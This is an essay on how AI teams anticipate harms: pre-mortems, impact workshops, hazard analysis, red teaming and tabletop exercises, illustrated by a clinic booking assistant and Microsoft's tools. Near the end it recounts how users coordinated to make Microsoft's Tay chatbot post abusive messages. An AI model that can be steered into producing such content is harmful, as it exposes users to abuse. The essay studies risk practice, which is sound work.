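# Pre-mortems and worst-case scenario analysis in AI development

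## What teams are asked to do when they list bad outcomes

Before they release an AI system, many development teams try to write down the ways it could do harm. Some do it in a meeting, some fill in a form, and some work through a long engineering analysis. Most of the methods come from project management, safety engineering and computer security. Each method produces a set of harm scenarios, each of which describes how a system, a person or group, and a setting combine to cause a specific harm.

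Suppose a clinic plans to use an AI assistant that reads messages patients write in their own words, judges how urgent each one is, and either offers an appointment or passes the patient to a nurse. A harm scenario for this assistant must be specific enough that someone can check whether it would happen. For example, "A diabetic patient mentions a sore foot, the assistant books a routine visit in three weeks, and an infection spreads" is a harm scenario, while "The assistant could hurt patients" is too vague to check.

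There is little evidence that such exercises prevent harm. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this kind of work in companies. Of these studies, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The review found that toolkits and guidelines were more widely used than before, but the staff using them often lacked training, organisational support, and tools that fitted their daily work.

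### Five exercises

| Exercise | The question | When teams usually run it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | The project has failed. Why? | At the start, once there is a plan |
| Impact workshop | Whom could this system affect, how could it harm them, and what could we do about it? | During design, and again when the use changes |
| Hazard analysis | Which states of the system are dangerous, and what leads into them? | During design, once the team can draw the system's parts and controls |
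| Red teaming | Can we make the actual system fail? | Once a working version exists |
| Tabletop exercise | The emergency has begun. Who does what? | Once there is a response plan to rehearse |

The pre-mortem depends on a change of tense. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) explains that the leader asks what *did* go wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight, which means explaining an imagined future event as if it had certainly happened.

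An impact workshop is a structured meeting about how an AI system could affect people who are not present. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) defines the workshop's written counterpart, the impact assessment, as a formal, documented process for considering effects on individuals, groups and societies.

Hazard analysis starts from the system instead and works through it step by step, so teams don't have to rely on what happens to come to mind. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied one such method, STPA, to advanced AI systems and found that it could identify causes that a less structured search may miss. Mylius also noted that the leading AI companies do not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

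Red teaming differs from these three because the team attacks a real system, which can surprise people in ways that a description cannot. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model can all change what a red team finds, so finding no problems does not show that the risk is low. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a broader form of red teaming, at seven stages from a system's inception to its retirement, which would include much of what a workshop does.

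In a tabletop exercise, teams assume the harm has occurred and rehearse their response. The glossary entry *tabletop materials*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a discussion in which a facilitator presents a scenario and staff talk through their roles in it.

### The common sequence

Official guidance differs in vocabulary far more than in content. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary American framework now under revision, divides the work into mapping, measuring and managing risks, with governance running through all of it. The *International AI Safety Report* has identification, analysis, mitigation and governance. The ISO/IEC draft starts with the system, its data, its setting and the people it touches, and only then turns to harms, misuse and remedies. Underneath, a team does roughly this:

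1. It describes the system, its users and the setting.
2. It lists harms.
3. It groups them, often with a harm taxonomy, which is a list of kinds of harm that can prompt ideas or sort them.
4. It decides which scenarios are in scope, meaning that it selects them for further analysis, testing or mitigation.
5. It gives each scenario in scope a test, a mitigation and an owner.

A mitigation is a change to the system, its use or its release that should make a harm rarer or smaller. The owner is the person accountable for it. Teams in many industries keep these entries in a risk register, a running record of risks, priorities, owners and plans.

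The order of the steps matters because each one limits the next, even though real projects loop back and NIST says its actions are neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps. If the clinic's description mentions patients and receptionists but omits the daughter who writes on behalf of her father, nobody will list the harms that come from her guessing at his symptoms. In the ISO/IEC draft, the description is also meant to cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes unintended uses that follow from readily predictable behaviour, such as patients discovering that the words "chest pain" get them an earlier slot.

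NIST asks teams to record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. It then expects them to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead, but recording a likelihood doesn't determine who decides whether it is low enough.

### Where a harm can drop out

Much of the discussion of these exercises in AI goes back to a short workshop paper, *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020). That year NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors to add statements about possible misuse and the consequences of failure to their papers. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination* examined what was written in preprints of 35 accepted papers. Its title comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who distinguished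 forecasts that fail from lack of nerve, when people don't imagine new possibilities at all, from those that fail from lack of imagination, when their picture of the future is too limited to match what happens.

In the statements, Boyarskaya and colleagues found that some authors counted benefits to companies as benefits in general, or thought of harm only as war or mass disaster. Others blamed bad outcomes on future users and engineers, or said the question didn't apply to theoretical work. Boyarskaya and colleagues also found better habits, such as admitting uncertainty or working through concrete failures. They doubted that checklists would fix the problems, since a general list ignores differences between systems and may narrow what people look for. They recommended thinking through who is affected (including people who never use the system), how those people interact with it, and under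 what circumstances harm would occur.

The paper offers its diagnosis as a conjecture. Its sample was whatever preprints were online before a workshop deadline, and it reports themes without counting them. Several of the themes also look like something other than poor imagination. An author who writes that the benefits of a dataset outweigh risks further downstream has thought of those risks and set them aside. More brainstorming would not have helped. So it is worth separating four points at which a harm can be lost:

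1. Unimagined: nobody thinks of it.
2. Out of scope: somebody thinks of it, and the team sets it aside.
3. Untested: the team puts it in scope, but no test examines it.
4. Overruled: a test produces a warning, and the people in charge of the release go ahead anyway.

Most theoretical work focuses on unimagined harms. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) sort catastrophes into the unimagined, the imagined and those that have happened. They propose writing scenarios regularly to move events out of the first group. Their model assumes that people record whatever they imagine and never forget it. That assumption is optimistic for a company, since three of the four losses happen after somebody has had the idea.

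Companies criticized on this point sometimes say that nobody can anticipate everything. In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond argues that they should still look for harms, and suggests studying past incidents, changing assumptions about the business, and asking future users of the product to write scenarios. The problem is harder when someone at the company already knows the relevant fact but doesn't connect it to a harm. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives the example of a developer who knows that a cache keeps data for 72 hours after deletion but thinks of this as an engineering trade-off, so the privacy harm is never listed because nobody links it to the cache.

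Scope decisions can come from far above the team. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework, according to the page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). An organisation can also make them before anyone lists harms, since the ISO/IEC draft lets it use a brief screening to decide whether a system needs a full assessment. The reasons for leaving something out are often hard to find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades labs' published rules on the severe risks they track, and gives one developer 25% for justifying its exclusions. The developer gave general grounds but did not state what levels of impact or measurability led it to exclude a risk.

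Untested harms are the easiest to trace, at least in principle, because NIST asks teams to start by measuring the most significant risks and to document whatever they will not or cannot measure. Overruled warnings are harder to trace because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds, there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Gogoll argues that good warnings are overruled partly because colleagues trust a developer on how the code behaves but discount the same developer's view of how that behaviour will affect people. Gogoll concludes that no single remedy, whether ethics training, a review board or a reporting channel, is enough on its own. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the list above, where each failure needs a different fix. Going ahead despite a warning isn't always a mistake, because tests give false alarms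 and a team that obeyed every one might never release anything.

### How bad, and how often

In worst-case analysis, teams look for the most severe outcome a system could contribute to, however rare, while in a survey of likely harms they look for what will go wrong often. Teams commonly rank both kinds of outcome together by priority, for instance with a grid of likelihood against impact, and the clinic assistant example shows the problem with doing so.

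Suppose the assistant handles 40,000 requests a year. In one scenario, it books 2% of patients into the wrong kind of appointment, so 800 people a year lose about two hours each. In the other, a patient describes a heart attack as indigestion, the assistant offers a routine visit, and the patient dies. The team guesses this would happen once in five years.

The wrong appointment ranks first by frequency, since it happens 4,000 times as often as the heart attack, but the heart attack ranks first by severity. Multiplying frequency by severity gives 1,600 lost hours a year for the wrong appointment and 0.2 deaths a year for the heart attack. To compare them, the team has to decide how many lost hours are as bad as one death. The heart attack ranks first if that number is above 8,000 (1,600 divided by 0.2). This threshold depends on the team's guess about how often the death would happen. If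 it would happen once in fifty years instead of once in five, the threshold rises to 80,000 hours. A single ranking leaves out both the exchange rate and the death's frequency, and the team hasn't measured either.

The scenarios also need different tests. A random sample of 500 ordinary requests should contain about ten wrong appointments, which is enough to notice. The fatal error occurs once in 200,000 requests, so the same sample has about a 1 in 400 chance of including it. To find it, somebody has to write messages in which people describe heart attacks badly. It makes more sense to keep two lists and reserve some testing for each.

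Several authors want to make sure that teams include rare, severe outcomes. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) urged NIST to explicitly include the factors behind catastrophes in the scope of assessments, and offered a magnitude scale that includes harm to a whole society. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of treating the worst event so far as the worst possible. They cite as a model a US terrorism-insurance exercise in which insurers had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, a kind of attack that had never happened.

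Worst-case lists can also miss harm to individuals. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged the severity of 24 risks and placed dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power among the most severe. Even assuming cost-effective mitigations, they gave each risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. These judgments may help a government set priorities, but they are little use to a clinic with 800 misplaced patients. Some of the NeurIPS authors overlooked harm to individuals because they equated harm with mass disaster.

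### Early and late

Whatever method a team uses, timing makes the task harder. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote the technology scholar David Collingridge: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two responses to this dilemma: keeping the rules flexible or trying to predict possible futures early.

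AI teams have partly technical reasons to consider bad outcomes early. Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, report that repairing ethical problems after training and deployment is often infeasible. *ECHO* (2025) similarly notes that room for fundamental change shrinks as a project commits its resources. Jung and colleagues therefore want teams to raise ethical concerns while they are still choosing what to build. The professionals who tried this in their study were receptive and identified ideas with low risk and high benefit, but the study did not follow those ideas into use. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback, which is that innovators often can't tell so early whether they can deliver a capability or what errors it will make.

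At the clinic, an early workshop could decide that the assistant will only book appointments and that a nurse will judge urgency. In the first month, that takes one line in a plan, but the team doesn't yet know that patients play down their symptoms when they type. Three months of real conversations would show this, and by then the clinic may have reassigned the staff who used to answer the phones. The team could then only add a warning message, filter for certain words, or stop the assistant from judging urgency.

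The usual compromise is to repeat the exercise. The ISO/IEC draft recommends considering a new assessment whenever the intended use, users, data, performance or surroundings change, and doing it before the change takes effect. This works when someone decides on the change. But users of general-purpose models may find new applications by themselves, according to a passage quoted by Carpenter and colleagues. When they do, the use changes without the team knowing it should meet.

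## The pre-mortem and the experiments that tested it

A pre-mortem takes about an hour, and teams are more likely to repeat a short exercise. That may help explain why managers adopted the method much faster than researchers tested it. Dickinson searched for it on Google in March 2018 and got 278,000 results (*Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, 2018). Dickinson described only five studies since the psychologist Gary Klein's 2007 article, and thought they made up most of the research.

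### An hour at the clinic

Klein sets out the procedure in a few paragraphs. The US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*, adds some detail. Together they come to this:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In the handout, the leader looks into a crystal ball, which shows a total, embarrassing disaster but is too cheap to show the cause.
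3. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, working alone. The handout allows three minutes. People should include the reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, then the next person reads out a different one, and so on round the table until the list is complete.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. The handout suggests dealing with the two or three worst problems first, holding a second meeting about the others, and rereading the list every three or four months.

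Organisations vary the pre-mortem procedure. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), by EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, allows up to 20 minutes of silent writing and suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

Suppose the clinic holds a pre-mortem before it signs the contract for its assistant. Five people have read the plan. The practice manager tells them: "It is a year from now. We switched the assistant off last week, and nobody wants to talk about it. Why?" Their lists might include these answers:

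| Who wrote it | Why the project failed | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Practice manager | The supplier charged per message, and patients wrote three times as often as they used to ring | Agree a cap on the monthly bill |
| Receptionist | Patients didn't trust it, so they wrote and then rang as well | Have a named member of staff confirm each booking |
| Nurse | It passed me sixty messages before noon, and on my days off nobody read them | Pay for cover before launch |
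| Doctor | One of the partners never wanted it and told patients to keep ringing | Settle the disagreement before signing |
| Developer | The booking system changed its format, and for a whole weekend the assistant confirmed appointments that didn't exist | Check every day that the bookings are real |

The doctor's answer is the kind Klein hopes for, because everyone in the room may already know it. The nurse's answer includes a danger to patients, since an urgent message could go unread for a day. But most of the list is about a service that cost too much, broke down or annoyed people, which is what the practice manager asked about.

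### Certainty and permission

Klein gives two reasons why a pre-mortem should work better than asking what might go wrong. One is that it treats the failure as certain. According to the handout, people who worry about a plan still tend to assume that it will work, which limits the flaws they look for. Once the leader declares that the plan has failed, they have a failure to explain. Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022), add the practical benefit that the team doesn't spend its time arguing about how likely failure is.

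The other reason is that pretending the project has already failed makes it acceptable for doubters to speak. An employee who says "this will fail when the chief executive leaves" sounds disloyal, but the same remark is an ordinary answer when the boss has just asked why the project failed. In one of Klein's examples, an executive at a very large company gave almost the same explanation for the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project.

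In another pre-mortem, for software that planned military air campaigns, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

McDermott (2023) describes the same silence in a class Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the workshop agenda, then asked for questions or comments on the plan. Nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but had explained them away.

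Of the two mechanisms, certainty should help people think of new reasons, while permission should help them voice reasons they already have in mind. If an engineer privately expects a harm but never mentions it, it will be missing from the team's list, just as if nobody had thought of it.

### What the 30% measured

The evidence for the first mechanism goes back to an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. Their result is the only research finding Klein cites in his article, where he writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

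Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen, as Collins points out in *The premortem*. A team that would have listed ten reasons might therefore list thirteen, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so we don't know whether the extra three would be correct, useful or even plausible.

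The mistaken version has spread into work with practical consequences. EFCOG's guidance for nuclear sites gives the figure as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* describes an exercise in which health-centre staff imagined that a new clinic procedure had failed. It gives the figure as a 30% gain in "the accuracy of identifying future outcomes", which the 1989 experiment did not measure.

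Mitchell, Russo and Pennington also separated two things that a pre-mortem combines: treating the event as certain and placing it in the past. Certainty mattered more. People wrote longer explanations for events they took as certain, and relied more on specific episodes, whether those events lay in the past or the future. If this carries over to pre-mortems, a team need not imagine that the failure has already happened, as long as it treats the failure as certain. The practice manager could say "We will switch the assistant off next March. Why?" and lose little, but "What if we had to switch it off?" would work less well because it leaves the failure uncertain.

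### Confidence

Most later experiments measured something other than the number of reasons. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins published one of the best known. They gave 178 university students a plan for responding to an outbreak of H1N1 flu and divided them into five groups. One group did a pre-mortem, one listed pros and cons, one listed only cons, one gave a general critique, and a control group did none of these.

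According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. The experimenters credited both treating the failure as certain and focusing on the reasons for it.

*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, used a more everyday plan, in which a university's IT department responds to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password or lose network access. Of 53 students, some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the pre-mortem group lost significantly more confidence than the group given the unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no detectable difference between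 doing the pre-mortem alone and doing it in a group. A sample of this size would reveal only a fairly large difference, but the result does suggest that the loss of confidence doesn't depend on hearing colleagues' doubts.

Lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident before. In both experiments, the students judged a plan on paper, and no outcome showed how confident they should have been. Imagining failure would probably have lowered their confidence in a good plan too. The students also had little reason to keep quiet, since they had not written the plans and their jobs were not at stake. The experiments are therefore evidence that imagining failure makes people more doubtful, but only weak evidence that it helps worried employees speak up.

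### Risks found and errors made

The strongest test of whether pre-mortems find the right risks comes from a 2016 study by Darren Gallop, Chris Willy and John Bischoff. They recruited 101 experienced managers and engineers from government and the defence industry. Working in randomly assigned teams of four to six, 51 used a pre-mortem and 50 used ordinary brainstorming. After training in their method, all the teams received the same plan to upgrade a torpedo that exploded only on contact by adding a fuse that could set it off near its target. They had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes.

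As Collins describes it, a panel of senior academics then scored each team's work without knowing which method the team had used. A risk counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The panel scored the recommended changes for creativity and usefulness in the same way. Because the plan came from a real historical case, the panel could also check whether teams had found the rare, severe risks that the original project had missed.

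The pre-mortem teams produced more quality risks, better changes and more of those missed risks. Gallop (2018), in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the pre-mortem did better in three of the study's hypothesis tests. This result deserves more weight than a fall in confidence, because the experimenters had an answer key and the participants had relevant experience. Still, 101 people in teams of that size make only between 17 and 25 teams, and they all worked on the same torpedo.

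A related experiment on fraud also favored the pre-mortem. In 2009, Ken Trotman, Roger Simnett and Amna Khalifa tested 111 auditors from one of the "Big Four" accounting firms and found that the pre-mortem beat brainstorming on the number and quality of fraud risks identified, according to Dickinson.

Only one of these experiments followed people as they carried out their plans. At Michigan Technological University, small teams of army cadets attempted six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course, using a short version of the pre-mortem on three and their usual way of checking a plan on the other three. *Premortem light* (2016) reports results for 48 cadets, while a later account gives 52. Teams made fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach when they used the pre-mortem, and they took no longer overall. The challenges were short, and the cadets found out almost at once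 whether their plans had worked, whereas AI developers may wait months.

Further experiments at the same university compared the pre-mortem with a worst-case method. This is a harder test than comparing it with brainstorming, because both methods direct attention to things going badly. Among 72 people evaluating their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced. In another experiment, 82 people worked on a complex, unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons. A team with time for both might do better to run both, though the experiments did not test that combination.

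### Thirty-nine pre-mortems at a nuclear site

Real projects provide larger numbers than experiments but weaker comparisons. EFCOG's review covers almost eight years of pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear site where contractors manage liquid radioactive waste. Staff identified 1,232 risks in 39 sessions, with an average of 32 per session and a range of 11 to 60. A typical session lasted about three hours, including time to decide what to do about each risk.

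EFCOG then looked at projects that later compiled a full risk register. Of the 425 risks in those registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems. Staff found the other 26% later by going through each project activity, often with guide lists. EFCOG concluded that the pre-mortem identifies risks far more efficiently than other techniques and recommended it to other sites.

The people who reached this conclusion were judging their own method, and the 74% figure makes it look better than it should. The pre-mortem always came first, so it got credit for every risk that both methods would have found. Suppose a project has 100 risks and two equally good methods would each find 65 of them, independently of each other. The first method gets credit for 65, and the second adds 65% of the remaining 35, or about 23. The register then contains 88 risks, 74% of them from the first method. The Savannah River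 figures are therefore consistent with a pre-mortem no better than the reviews that followed it.

EFCOG found that the two methods produced similar proportions of major, moderate and low risks, so those reviews did not pick up only trivia. It did not compare the lists with what later went wrong. The figures do show that ordinary project teams can list many risks in a morning, and that a careful second look will add more.

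### What people do with the list

A pre-mortem's list of risks helps only if somebody changes the plan, and the evidence that teams do so is mixed. Dickinson describes an experiment with 187 undergraduates in six classes, in which teams that held a pre-mortem went on to take steps to improve their results. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023), Roose, Lehman and Veinott followed ten teams, 68 people in all, through the early part of a year-long project. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to reduce them. One of the main reasons was that their games were too complicated, with too many levels or branching paths, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their games.

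*Problems with Premortems*, by Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, challenges the technique more directly. In three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy-football results, set themselves a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some then imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise. Participants could then try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction.

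The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to take action. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), a presentation of the work, appeared in the *Academy of Management Proceedings*.

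Some of the blame may have been reasonable, since the participants could not control a basketball playoff. They were also working alone on their own predictions and goals. In Klein's procedure, a colleague can name a cause that the project manager would rather leave out, and the project manager is supposed to revise the plan afterwards. So the studies are a better test of prospective hindsight by one person than of the full meeting. But they do expose a weakness that the meeting has to overcome, because the project manager can't fix the plan if the only causes listed are bad luck.

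Users are an obvious outside cause for AI developers to blame. In the study by Boyarskaya and colleagues, some NeurIPS authors had already placed responsibility for bad outcomes on future users and engineers. In a pre-mortem, "somebody misused it" is a plausible answer, and often a true one, but it needs a follow-up about what the team did to make the misuse easy. The American research organisation MITRE covers both sides in its *Premortem Instructions* (2018), with prompts about what others did to cause the failure and what "we" did and failed to do.

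*Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, a 2019 manuscript by Klein, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, criticizes the misuse of pre-mortems on Wall Street. *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, a Capital Allocators podcast episode with all three, calls the manuscript a detailed look at how to run a pre-mortem properly. *Pre-mortem Method for Risk Analysis Part 2*, a course from Klein's training company, ShadowBox Training, warns novice facilitators about six common mistakes.

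Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer cite the manuscript, so it is not a reply to them. Poor facilitation could explain some disappointing pre-mortems, but people can use it to excuse almost any bad result unless someone specifies in advance what a proper session requires.

Dickinson's remedy is to repeat the exercise halfway through the project. It draws on a 1988 field study of eight task forces by Connie Gersick, who found that teams tended to settle into habits at their first meeting, became open to change around the midpoint, and were hard to influence after that. Feedback from fourteen executive MBA students helped Dickinson refine the idea, but it can't show whether a second session leads to more changes than the first.

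### Whose failure?

These experiments mostly concern plans that fail to do what their makers want. When a plan is meant to protect people, as with the flu plan, failure and harm largely coincide. But a commercial AI product may sell well, meet its budget and please most of its users while harming some of them, or people who have never used it. If the leader announces that such a project has failed, the team will look for reasons why customers left or the software broke, and may never consider the harms the product could cause even if it succeeded.

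Bettin and colleagues give an unusually clear example because they published their full lists of failures and solutions. Their team of six was designing a service that would lend tablets through libraries and connect people with little computer experience to human tutors by video. They held two pre-mortems in an hour and a half, which were productive by the usual standards. Assuming that the system had "catastrophically failed", the team came up with 30 failures and 33 possible solutions, 15 of which were new to everyone on the team.

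Almost all the failures, though, involve a service that is unavailable, broken or unused. The tablet runs out of battery, the video software goes down, no tutors log on, the library closes, or nobody knows that the service exists. A microphone left on is about the most direct harm to a learner on the lists. No one wrote that a learner masters the tablet and then loses their savings to an online fraud, perhaps because in that scenario the tutoring has worked. Bettin and colleagues warn that a pre-mortem can't guarantee completeness. For high-hazard systems, they say it should accompany more deliberate methods rather than replace them, and they suggest combining it with an existing list of risks.

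The clinic could keep the procedure and change the announcement. This time the practice manager says: "It is a year from now. The assistant is a success. The phones are quiet, it came in under budget, and two other clinics have bought it. We have just learned that it has been harming patients. How?" The answers might now look like this:

- The receptionist writes that patients who can't type still ring, but the clinic has cut the phone staff to one and they wait forty minutes.
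- The nurse writes that patients take a routine appointment as a medical opinion. They think "it gave me three weeks, so it can't be serious", and stay at home when they get worse.
- The doctor writes that people using a second language send short messages, and that the assistant rates short messages as less urgent.
- The developer writes that a patient's husband read the appointment confirmation on a phone they share.

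None of these would have made the clinic switch the assistant off, so none is a good answer to the first question. In the receptionist's and developer's scenarios, the software works exactly as planned. Participants in the *Farsight* (2024) study of a tool for listing AI harms similarly looked for harms that occur even when a feature works as expected.

The person who writes the announcement therefore decides the scope of the exercise before anyone else has written a word. This decision is easy to miss because it looks like an instruction. Two of MITRE's prompts are about who is glad and who is sad about the failure, which brings in people outside the room. But MITRE defines failure as an activity not achieving its objective, so an activity that achieved its objective but caused harm would still fall outside the question. When the Developer Success Lab piloted a pre-mortem for engineers who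 were starting to use generative AI, it asked what "the patient dying" would mean for developers, their teams and their organisations. That is a good question to settle first, though a product team would have to add the people its system affects.

No published experiment appears to test pre-mortems on teams building AI systems. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends them as a way to plan for worst-case scenarios but doesn't test them. In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) compared the reasons students gave for a plan's failure with those GPT-4 gave. *InvThink* (2025) applies pre-mortem reasoning to language models. Neither paper tests pre-mortems that developers hold about their own product.

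Gallop's torpedo experiment is the closest substitute for a test on AI teams, since experienced engineers were changing a complicated system and had to find rare, severe risks. It gives some reason to expect that an AI team would find more technical dangers with a pre-mortem than by brainstorming. Klein's examples make it plausible that staff under pressure to launch would also speak more freely, particularly if the most senior person accepts the first awkward answer without arguing.

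Researchers could test the effect of the announcement fairly easily. They could give a few dozen development teams the same product plan, tell half that the product had failed and the other half that it had succeeded and hurt people, and count how many harms to outsiders each group listed. If the plan came from a real product with a known history, they could also check the answers against that history, as Gallop's panel did with the torpedo.

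## Impact workshops and assessment forms at Microsoft

The person who writes the single announcement that opens a pre-mortem decides which failures count, as does the person who writes the questions for an impact workshop or assessment form. Microsoft has published many of its questions in a card game, a guide to kinds of harm and a form for product teams. It has also publicly explained what went wrong with two of its chatbots, Tay in 2016 and Bing Chat in 2023. Readers can therefore compare what the company asked its staff to imagine with what its users went on to do.

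### Tay

On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Within 24 hours it was posting abusive messages, and by Friday the company had taken it offline. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in a blog post that day, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), also describes how the team had prepared. Microsoft already ran XiaoIce, a chatbot in China with about 40 million users, and wanted to know whether a similar one would be as captivating in a very different culture. The team built filters and ran user studies with diverse groups. It also stress-tested the chatbot under different conditions "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience".

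Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The post doesn't name the types of abuse or the weakness the attackers used. A spokesperson told eWeek that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). According to eWeek, Tay at first parroted what people wrote and later generated inflammatory messages of its own.

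By Microsoft's account, the team hadn't imagined this harm, since Lee took responsibility "for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". But whether that's accurate depends on how specific the team's list was. If someone had written "users will try to make Tay say hateful things", the team had imagined the harm and missed only one route to it. In that case, a longer list would have helped less than a few hostile testers. Microsoft didn't publish the list, so outsiders can't tell whether the team had imagined the harm. The stated aim of the stress tests does suggest a gap, because checking that Tay is pleasant to people who want to chat reveals little about how it will respond to people who want to ruin it.

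### A card game and a guide to harms

*Responsible innovation*, an early version of Microsoft's toolkit for product teams, describes a card game called Judgment Call. Players write reviews of their team's product from the perspective of a stakeholder, meaning anyone with something to gain or lose from the product. The cards give each player a stakeholder, a star rating and one of Microsoft's AI principles, such as fairness or transparency.

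Suppose the clinic from the earlier sections plays the game before it buys its booking assistant. The receptionist draws cards for a patient's daughter, transparency and one star, and writes: "I filled it in for my father, who can't type. I had to say how bad his pain was, so I guessed. Nobody told me that my guess would decide when he saw a doctor."

The one-star card works like the announcement in a pre-mortem, because the receptionist takes it as given that the assistant let someone down and only has to explain how. The game can also bring out complaints about a product that works exactly as planned, which the usual pre-mortem can miss. But people only write reviews if they know that a product has affected them. A patient who waits longer because the assistant rates short messages as less urgent would probably never find out, so a player who imagines that patient accurately would have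 nothing to complain about.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) write in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* that Judgment Call and similar approaches help teams find dilemmas and risks to stakeholders, but don't cover the full range of impacts and mitigations that an assessment needs.

Harms modeling gives the team a harm taxonomy to work through. Microsoft describes it as an informal framework, similar to the threat modeling that security engineers do, with four broad areas:

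- injury
- loss of access to important services
- violations of human rights
- damage to democracy and social structures

The team first sets out the technology's purpose, use cases and stakeholders, which Microsoft says can include places such as historic buildings and sacred spaces. The team then goes through the types of harm in each area, using a question and an example for each type. For instance, Microsoft's *Types of harm* lists overreliance on safety features under physical injury. Its question is how people might rely on the technology to keep them safe, and its example is a healthcare agent that misdiagnoses an illness.

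Finally, the team rates how severe each harm would be, how widely people would feel it, how likely it is and how often it would happen. Rating these separately distinguishes the clinic's missed heart attack from its wrong appointments, but the team still has to decide which harm to work on first.

Other organisations' workshops differ mainly in what the team does with its ideas. In consequence scanning, which the British think tank Doteveryone published in 2019, a team lists the intended and unintended consequences of a product or feature, good and bad. It then sorts them into those it can act on itself, those it can influence someone else to act on, and those it can only monitor. This makes a scope decision explicit by showing which harms the team has decided to monitor but not fix.

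Google's moral imagination workshops begin with the values behind a team's work. The team then discusses an invented future in which its technology brings those values into conflict, and considers what it should do differently now. A team could finish a workshop with a new view of its purpose but no list of harms. The Google researchers who developed the method present it as a complement to formal reviews.

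### The form

Microsoft's product teams also had to put their answers in writing. Version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules, required an assessment for every AI system. Microsoft (2022) released its Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template publicly that June and described it as the product of a multi-year effort, without mentioning Tay.

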